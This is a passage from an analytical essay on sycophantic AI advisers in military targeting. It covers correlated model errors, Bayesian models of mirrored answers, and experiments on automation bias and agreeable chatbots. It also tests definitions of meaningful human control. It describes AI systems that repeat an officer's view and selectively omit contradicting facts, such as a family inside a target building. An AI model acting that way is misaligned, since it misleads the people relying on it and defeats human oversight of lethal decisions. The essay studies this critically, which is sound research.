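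The model's own mistakes are a further difficulty, because copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on questions with one true and one false answer. The correlation between any two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. The team converted this into a number of independent forecasters:

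effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With ten copies, this gives 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. Accuracy did not improve as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

Preference training made the problem worse. In one family of models, the correlation rose after this training from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Preference training can therefore make a model agree with its user and make copies of the model agree with each other.

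Giving the lawyer a different company's model helps only partly. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that different models agreed with each other more than with the truth, and that the problem was worse among larger models and models from the same company. All of these tests used models that are now old or small, and none involved targeting, but nothing in them suggests that a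 second model would give a fully independent second opinion.

So whether the approver depends on the machine varies with the staff and time available, and dependence is more likely in a faster campaign. At the pace of the American campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, lawyers cannot telephone an observation post about each one. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, the first part of Annett and Giordano's essay, describes how a fast tempo leaves operators with formal authority but less time to deliberate, while the way the system ranks and frames information narrows their judgement.

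### How much a mirrored answer is worth

The last premise is that a machine that mirrors its operator supplies no new information. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in an Indian military journal, takes this view when it calls AI the commander's echo chamber. But real systems do not always mirror. In a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University working paper, as reported by TechTarget, a measurably sycophantic AI system still moved people away from their starting positions on average. The question is how much new information a system supplies when it mirrors some of the time.

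Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer. Take an officer who thinks there is a 70% chance that a target is lawful. An honest system returns "lawful" for 90% of lawful targets and, by mistake, for 20% of unlawful ones. A mirroring system repeats the officer's view, "lawful", with probability m, and otherwise gives the honest answer. (If the honest answer to each file is fixed, m is the same as the flip rate.)

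Among 1,000 targets like this one, 700 are lawful and 300 are not. The honest system returns "lawful" for 630 of the lawful targets and 60 of the unlawful ones. After a "lawful", the chance that the target really is lawful is therefore 630 ÷ 690, or 0.91. For any m, the formula is:

correct belief = 0.7 × (m + 0.9(1 − m)) ÷ [0.7 × (m + 0.9(1 − m)) + 0.3 × (m + 0.2(1 − m))]

| m | "Lawful" answers, lawful targets | "Lawful" answers, unlawful targets | Correct belief after "lawful" | Share of unlawful targets with a warning |
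|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630 | 60 | 0.91 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 665 | 180 | 0.79 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 686 | 252 | 0.73 | 16% |
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 0.70 | 0% |

The premise is strictly true only in the bottom row, where the system is Goldman's blind follower and the officer ends with the same 0.70 as before. In the other rows, the system's answer still carries some information, but less than it seems to.

An officer who does not know about the mirroring puts the probability that the strike is lawful at 0.91 in every row. If they approve strikes only when they are at least 85% sure, they approve every time the machine answers "lawful". An officer who knew the value of m would stop approving on the basis of that answer once m passed about 0.22.

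#### Rare objections

For any m below 1, an answer of "unlawful" is as strong evidence as it would be from an honest system. The honest system gives that answer for 70 of the lawful targets and 240 of the unlawful ones, so the officer's belief that the target is lawful should fall to 70 ÷ 310, or 0.23. At m = 0.8, the numbers are 14 and 48, and the belief is again 0.23, because mirroring suppresses correct and mistaken warnings in the same proportion. An officer whose assistant almost always agrees should therefore take a rare objection as seriously as one from an honest system, even though it may be tempting to treat it as a glitch.

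This holds only if the objections are based on the evidence, so occasional disagreement does not prove that a system is independent. If a developer trained a model to disagree with one answer in ten at random, to make it look independent, its objections would be worthless. This is the same case as Goldman's follower who agrees 80% of the time.

An officer who kept count of the system's answers might still miss the mirroring. A system that did not mirror the officer would return "unlawful" for 31% of these targets, so the chance of 20 "lawful" answers in a row would be less than one in a thousand. At m = 0.8, the chance would be about 28%. But the calculation assumes that three in ten of the officer's proposals are unlawful, and a confident officer would instead take the unbroken agreement as a sign of being good at choosing targets.

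In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar problem over longer conversations. Their user reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, begins undecided about some fact, and exchanges up to 100 messages with a chatbot that has a set probability of favouring the user's latest opinion. They ran 10,000 conversations at each setting and counted how often the user became 99% sure of something false. This happened in half the conversations when the chatbot always favoured the user's opinion and the user did not suspect it.

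Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to estimate how much, did far better. But they still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot when the rate of sycophancy was between 10% and 50%. From 60% upwards, errors became less common because users could detect the pattern and discount the answers. A moderately sycophantic assistant may therefore be more dangerous to a wary officer than a highly sycophantic one. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the rate for real models at 50% to 70%, based on work by Fanous and colleagues, but that is probably too high, since most of the changed answers in that study were corrections.

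#### Asking again

A worried officer may ask the assistant more than once. If the system always mirrors the officer's view and the officer treats each answer as new evidence from an honest system, a second answer of "lawful" raises their belief from 0.91 to 0.98, and a third raises it to 0.995. The correct belief stays at 0.70.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a person states a hypothesis, and a machine generates examples as if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over many such people, beliefs do not change, so the group gets no closer to the truth, but each person becomes increasingly certain of the hypothesis they stated. This happens even without wishful thinking, as long as the person mistakenly assumes that the examples come from the world. An experiment with 557 people gave broadly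 similar results.

#### True reports, badly chosen

Making an assistant cite only genuine documents may not solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that could not invent anything but could choose which true fact to mention. It misled people less often than one that fabricated evidence, but it still misled them. Among users who knew about sycophancy, the truthful chatbot produced false beliefs more effectively than the fabricating one, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

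In the officer's case, the assistant would cite two real reports of dark windows and an empty courtyard but leave out the one about the family. Anyone who checked the citations would find them accurate.

#### The officer's opinion as evidence

The one good reason for an assistant to consider the officer's opinion is that the officer may know something that is not in the files. An experienced commander's belief that a building is clear is some evidence that it is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that sycophancy and useful learning from what a user says use partly overlapping components inside a model. Training that reduces one may therefore reduce the other.

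But the officer has already taken their own opinion into account. Suppose the assistant combines the officer's 70% with the honest system's "lawful" and reports a 91% chance that the target is lawful. This estimate is correct, but if the officer treats it as a separate finding and combines it with their own belief, they count their opinion twice and arrive at 96%. The assistant can avoid this by reporting what the files show and leaving the officer's view out of the calculation. If the officer knows something that isn't in the files, they should state it as a fact that other people can check, such as "a patrol searched the building at noon".

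#### What awareness can fix

Kwik, of the Asser Institute, expects sycophancy to aggravate commanders' existing biases in the short term and to make whole organisations trust their systems too much in the long term. He recommends training users as well as changing the models, because he doubts that design alone can ever fully deal with sycophancy. The figures above partly support him. An officer who knows that m is 0.8 will hold a belief of 0.73 instead of 0.91 after a "lawful" answer, and may delay the strike until someone has looked at the building. But training does not restore the missing warnings. The mirroring system flags only 48 of the 300 unlawful targets, 192 fewer than the honest system would have, and even a well-trained officer has to find the problem with those 192 some other way.

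## What people do with machine advice

The calculations about mirrored answers assumed an officer who gives each answer its mathematically correct weight. Real people often trust machines too much or too little, and psychologists were studying both habits long before chatbots existed. Newer experiments test what happens when the machine is a chatbot that tends to agree with them.

### Automation bias and mirroring

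Automation bias is the habit of following a machine against other evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake it leads to. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an analyst passes on the label "troop carrier" although the video plainly shows a bus. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The same analyst might see a real troop carrier and not report it because no yellow box appeared around it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

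A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, since an analyst who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one.

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output, and mirroring is a machine's tendency to follow the view of the person using it. Together they preserve whichever view came first, which in a conversation with an assistant is usually the person's. The more weight people give to a machine's output, the more confident they become when it repeats their own opinion. Suppose an analyst faintly suspects that a van is carrying weapons and mentions this to a mirroring assistant, which replies that the van is probably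 carrying weapons. An analyst who distrusted machines would still have only a faint suspicion, but one with automation bias would mistake the reply for a finding.

Mirroring also makes errors of omission more dangerous. If an assistant leaves out the report about the family, an officer who relies on alerts will assume there is nothing to worry about. A mirroring assistant tends to leave out facts that contradict the officer, which are the ones he or she is least likely to look for, while an assistant that failed at random would sometimes miss facts the officer was going to check anyway.

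The usual tests of automation bias would not detect this combination, because they measure how often people abandon their own answer for the machine's. If an assistant always repeated an officer's answers, the officer could believe every word and never change an answer, and so would appear independent on these tests.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system with semi-automatic and automatic modes, according to a report by a psychologist who worked on it, published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 22 March they shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004).

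The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The events ran as follows:

1. The Tornado began its descent. Its flight path now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have.
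2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used.
3. A symbol on the battery's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

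Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the Patriot incidents as a whole. It described the system as largely automatic, with operators "trained to trust the system's software". This would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. In those conditions, even software that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would report about four false missiles for nine real ones. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which fits two friendly aircraft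 out of eleven targets.

The Tornado case only partly fits the definition of automation bias, though it is often cited as an example. The crew trusted a machine that was wrong, and waiting would probably have helped. But automation bias means following a machine despite other available evidence, and the crew had little other evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. Human approval failed partly because the person approving had only one source of information and one minute to decide.

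The Patriot software would have shown the same symbol whatever the crew believed, so mirroring played no part in the failure. The obvious response is to give people more control. A 2003 Army briefing recommended that crews run Patriot manually rather than automatically, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also called for more operator oversight.

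### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. More operator control would not have helped in this case, which they use as an example of algorithm aversion.

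The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that under stress they had misread the data, unconsciously making it fit the attack they were expecting.

People who reject a machine's output know what it is, and a colleague can ask them why they disagree, but people who misread it believe that the machine supports them. The Vincennes crew ended up in much the same position as an officer whose assistant mirrors the officer's views, although the ship's data did not depend on what anyone believed. Even when the machine is independent, therefore, human approval is not a safeguard unless the person takes in what the machine shows.

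A good language model between the crew and the data might have pointed out that the aircraft was climbing. But if the model had repeated what the crew expected, its summary would have described an attacking aircraft, and a second officer who read only the summary would have found nothing wrong. On the real ship, someone could have caught the mistake by rechecking the altitude readings.

### When the machine disagrees

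*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to advice on a military task. The 9,000 participants, from nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as its wing shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, and varied whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

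Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. How often they switched after advice from AI depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. The researchers' statistical model puts the rate at 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On their account, beginners avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

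Knowledge of AI seems to help people tell good advice from bad, at least if they are unsure of themselves. The switching rates alone do not establish this, because a switch could be an improvement. The people with the most background in AI switched less than the beginners, but they could just as well be the most averse to AI. A separate analysis of participants who had done badly during practice gives better evidence. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the switches that affected accuracy were improvements, which is no better than chance. Among those with the most, the share was nearly 70%.

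Success in the practice rounds made people less willing to change their minds. After advice from AI, participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong. This is reasonable when practice is a good guide to performance, but less reassuring when a commander is confident because of past operations and wrong about a particular building.

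In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where the picture had enough information to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from AI in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. A statistical model restricted to rounds in which the AI was wrong gave higher rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. How well tested the source was also mattered more to the cadets. They switched answers 8.5% of the time when the source had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it had not, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

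The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust of AI. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516, so they appear to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, got matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

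Neither study was designed to test how agreement affects people, but a modified version of the aircraft task could test this with only a small change. Researchers could give some participants advice that always repeated their first answer, let everyone look at the picture again, and count how many in each group did. If agreement discourages checking, fewer of the participants whose answers were repeated would look again.

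### When the machine agrees

Batista and Griffiths, whose work Defense One cited as a warning to the Pentagon, tested their mathematical argument with a puzzle from 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it with help from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then received another set of numbers. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two".

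The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples. For someone who had guessed "increases by two", a confirming example might be 8, 10, 12, and a disconfirming one might be 2, 8, 14. Both follow the true rule, but only the second shows that the guess is wrong.

| Chatbot's examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
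| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, yet they became more confident. The chatbot chose examples much as one told to confirm their guesses would, so it could produce this result without stating anything false.

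About seven in ten people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but their confidence usually fell sharply. Such doubt would be valuable in an officer approving a strike, who could then delay it or send someone to look. An officer who is equally wrong but more confident will not see a reason to wait.

The puzzle suits the researchers' argument unusually well. Any example that fits "increases by two from an even number" also fits the true rule, so confirming examples can never expose the mistake. In other situations, a confirming search can sometimes turn up a contradiction, as when someone looking for photographs of an empty courtyard finds one with washing on the line. The stakes were also low, since the typical participant spent 5.4 minutes on the study. Of those who saw random examples, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones.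 This difference may have affected the average changes in confidence.

#### Failing to notice

Officers may not recognise when an assistant is being agreeable, and so may not discount what it says. Most participants failed to recognise this in an experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), reported in *Invisible Saboteurs*. The researchers asked 24 students, all novices in machine learning, to repair two faulty programs with four planted errors in each. Every student worked with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Both chatbots received the same notes on what the student had misunderstood, so the sycophantic one had the information it needed to correct the student.

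With the sycophantic chatbot, students did significantly worse on the task, were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent more time following unhelpful advice. But they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them.

The sample of 24 students was small, and novices are more likely than experts to hold the kind of misconception that a chatbot can reinforce. But the students used both chatbots and could compare them, which most officers will not be able to do. An officer with a single assistant has to notice that something is missing from its answers without seeing a fuller version.

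#### Feeling in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal quarrels, where people have more reason to want agreement. Their two experiments, published in *Science* in March 2026, involved 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which most outside observers thought they were in the wrong, and read an AI system's reply. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some had a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and others had one that did not.

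People who received sycophantic replies rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale in the imagined dispute, and 1.04 points more in the real one. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. The effects held after adjustment for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to people who knew little about the technology. In the real disputes, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

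An exploratory analysis suggests one way this may have happened. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or to consider that person's point of view. An assistant that fails to mention the people inside a building would be making a similar omission, with far worse consequences.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the system more. If officers respond the same way, their satisfaction with an assistant is a poor guide to whether it works as a check on them.

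#### An agreeable chatbot that changed minds

The Carnegie Mellon experiment mentioned earlier found an effect in the opposite direction. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings, sharing money with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before deciding. The default opening message to the chatbot included this leaning.

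The ordinary chatbot, based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more agreeable than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet people who began on opposite sides moved closer together, when reinforcing their leanings should have pushed them further apart. Without a chatbot, the average gap between the two sides was 1.03 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices vary. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth.

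Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two sides further apart. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was statistically significant in only 10. Conlon and Schwardmann found no type of task in which the gap widened on average.

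Sycophancy still did some harm. When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the narrowing effect almost disappeared, leaving a change of 0.03 that was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than flattery did.

The results for accuracy and certainty are more worrying for human approval. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who used no chatbot, and they felt more certain. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more but reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. A more agreeable assistant may therefore make an officer more certain of a decision while improving it less.

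### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments used different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. Cheng and colleagues and Bo and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that did not endorse or reinforce the user's mistakes, and Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with a source of random examples. A sycophantic assistant can be better than nothing and still much worse than an honest one. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a machine that mirrors its operator only sometimes still provides some information.

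The right comparison for an armed force depends on what the assistant replaces. If an officer would otherwise have decided alone, even a fairly sycophantic assistant may improve the decision. But if the assistant replaces an analyst who would have mentioned a family in the target building, the officer loses a check on the decision. Comparing the assistant with no advice would then overstate its value.

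The kind of information also matters. Many considerations bear on how much money to invest, and the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment raised a fair number that went against the user's leaning. The researchers suggest that people neglect such arguments, so hearing even a few can have a large effect. A targeting decision, however, may depend on a single fact. An assistant could raise several objections to a strike, such as the cost of the munition or the chance of bad weather, and still leave out the family. It would score well on a measure of how balanced its arguments were, and the officer might even become more hesitant, but the most important error would remain.

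Moving away from one's first leaning is also not always an improvement, since some people lean the right way to begin with. The conversations improved accuracy on average, but the gain was modest and came from tasks such as tax calculations, where the chatbot could often work out the answer from the question. An assistant cannot work out from a question who is inside a building.

People may also respond differently when their own conduct is in question. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about quarrels in which the participants had a stake in being right, while most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks gave people little reason to defend their first thoughts. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved. They report that a study of four divisive political issues by Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard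 models, though models instructed to be sycophantic sometimes shifted people's attitudes. An analyst looking at a new image is perhaps more like someone doing one of the economic tasks. A commander who has already defended a plan to superiors is more like the people in the quarrels, and a model's agreement might more easily strengthen the commander's belief in a mistaken plan.

The experimental results also seem to conflict on what users like. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic system, while Conlon and Schwardmann's rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. These findings can both be true if people like the amount of agreement they get from ordinary chatbots but not much more. In that case, users will not push developers towards either ever more agreeable models or candid ones.

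### From volunteers to officers

Almost everyone in these experiments was a civilian. Horowitz and Kahn defended this choice by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The West Point results count against that assumption, because cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age and education. The cadets had also done much better during practice, answering 77% of questions correctly compared with the civilians' 52%, and they were less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than humans.

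The study cannot show that military training protects people from automation bias, because the cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and may have differed from them before arriving at West Point. The cadets were also students completing a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, and none of them was responsible for a real strike. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

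Training can also increase reliance on a machine. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were fully trained and had learned to trust the system and fire early. How trained officers respond to AI probably depends on what they have practised and what their unit expects of them. Results from one service or country may not apply to another.

Time pressure in the experiments was mild compared with that in war. The aircraft task gave people only seconds to look, but mistakes had no consequences. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had at least two and a half minutes to talk to the chatbot, more than twice as long as the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. Effects were no larger in the tasks where participants deliberated longer, which suggests that a useful counterargument can work quickly, though someone still has to read it. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two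 weeks of a conflict, a force has worked through much of its target list and the pressure to find new targets grows. Defense One also described research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Officers in a long campaign could therefore face growing pressure to find targets while also checking the machine's results less.

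Officers have experience that volunteers lack, and it should help them catch some mistakes. Someone who has planned many strikes may recognise an implausible estimate of blast damage, much as an expert programmer would have seen through the bad advice that misled the students. But that experience would not help an officer discover that the family had arrived.

The cadets' resistance to bad advice would not help them much with an assistant that mirrors their views. In the aircraft task, they avoided being misled by keeping their first answer when the machine contradicted it. A mirroring assistant would agree with their first answer, so they would need to doubt that answer without seeing anything on the screen that contradicts it.

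## Definitions of meaningful human control, tested

People often fail to notice that a machine is agreeing with them, so it would help if the rules on human control excluded such machines or required someone to check for them. Most proposals for these rules use the phrase "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 paper on autonomous weapons, and others have since defined it differently. They were mainly worried about machines that act without people. A machine that agrees with its user too readily poses nearly the opposite problem, and the definitions may not cover it.

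To find out, we can apply each definition to three machines:

- A rifle fires where the soldier points it, and the soldier can see the target.
- An honest adviser answers from the files, whatever the officer thinks, though it sometimes makes mistakes.
- A mirroring adviser always repeats the officer's stated view.

Both advisers face the earlier case of the officer and the building, and the officer has no other source of information. The honest adviser mentions the report of a family inside, and the mirroring adviser confirms that the building is clear. The soldier and the officer both have time to think, and both must answer for what they do.

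A good definition should pass the rifle and the honest adviser but fail the mirroring adviser. The rifle tests whether a definition demands too much. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, argue that states will not adopt a definition that excludes weapons they already use without controversy. They criticise the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of scholars, for requiring commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to call off the attack. Commanders have lacked that awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and they could not call off an attack once a stone had left a sling.

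### Article 36's four elements

Article 36 (2016) begins with a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation. Such a person is not in control in any substantial sense. The group then lists what human control needs:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It responds in expected ways, seldom fails, fails safely when it does, and makes sense to its ordinary users.
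2. The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings, including any civilians there.
3. A person makes a judgement and acts on it while the information is still current, and someone can intervene later if necessary.
4. The commander is accountable for the attack, and so are the people who supply the technology and the information.

The mirroring adviser meets several of these requirements. It is more predictable than the honest adviser, because an officer who knew how it worked could write out its answers in advance. The officer also makes a timely judgement and is accountable for it. If the adviser fails any requirement, it must be transparency or accuracy.

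*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by Roff and Moyes, gives a fuller version of the same list. Moyes was Article 36's managing partner. The paper calls a system transparent if a user can interrogate it about the reasoning behind its actions. A language model will readily answer such questions, but its justifications tend to fit what the user expects, as CSET's brief for commanders warned. If the officer asks why the adviser thinks the building is clear, it might cite dark windows and an empty courtyard, and the officer could easily mistake that answer for transparency.

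The requirement for accurate information excludes the mirroring adviser only when the officer is wrong. It seems to work in this case because the officer has a false belief about civilians. If the building really were empty, the adviser's answer would be accurate and meet the requirement, even though it would have been the same with a family inside. An honest adviser working from an old map could fail, because the requirement excludes false answers whatever their cause. Before a strike, nobody applying the requirement would know whether the officer was wrong.

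### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre base their definition on how armed forces use weapons today. It requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, "given what they know" about the target, the weapon and the context. The weapon's design and testing, and the training of its operators, must also ensure effective control.

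As an example of what this excludes, they describe a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light bulb comes on. The mirroring adviser is like a bulb that comes on whenever the person already wants to press the button. An officer who relies on it has thought about the strike and decided on it rather than acting by reflex, so the decision is conscious, but the adviser has not made it any better informed.

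The second part of the definition could mean that the strike must be lawful if the officer's beliefs are true, as a strike on an empty military building would be. Or it could mean that the officer's information must be good enough to establish that the strike is lawful, which a repetition of the officer's own opinion is not. The rest of Horowitz and Scharre's paper supports the second reading. They accept that a fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft beyond visual range using only information from sensors and computers, and that people in a chain of command rely on each other's decisions. But they add that such reliance "does not mean blind trust". The pilot can rely on a radar because it would show that the sky was empty even if the pilot expected an enemy. On this reading, the mirroring adviser fails the test, at least when the officer has no other source of information.

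The testing requirement could expose the mirroring before anyone relied on the adviser. A statement to the UN talks by CNAS (2015), the think tank that published the paper, specifies testing "in a realistic operating environment". For an adviser, a realistic environment includes officers who state their opinions. If testers asked only neutrally worded questions, they would give the adviser no opinion to repeat and might find nothing wrong. The requirement also refers only to weapons, so an armed force could satisfy its wording by testing a bomb without testing the software that helped choose the target.

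### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a philosophical definition adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The theory holds people responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting out of a phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second.

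The first condition becomes "tracking", which requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The second becomes "tracing", which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects.

The rifle passes because a "system" here includes people as well as equipment. If a child steps in front of the target, the soldier sees the child and does not fire, so the system of soldier and rifle responds to the child's presence.

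The mirroring adviser fails the tracing condition if nobody both understands the machine's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. This could easily happen with a language model. Its developer may know that it tends to agree with users, while the officer takes its answer for an independent finding.

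Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the theory deliberately leaves open how much understanding tracing requires, from knowing how a system typically behaves to having expert knowledge of its inner workings. Knowing the typical behaviour is enough to guard against mirroring, because the officer needs to know the flip rate and not what happens in each layer of the model. But telling the officer about the mirroring would satisfy tracing without bringing the family to the officer's attention.

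#### What counts as a reason

The mirroring adviser changes its answer whenever the officer's stated opinion changes. Whether this responsiveness counts as tracking depends on how "reason" is defined.

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons. In the debate about tracking, motivating reasons are mental states that lead a person to act, such as the officer's belief that the building is clear. Normative reasons are facts that count for or against an action. The family's presence is a normative reason against the strike, even though the officer does not know about it.

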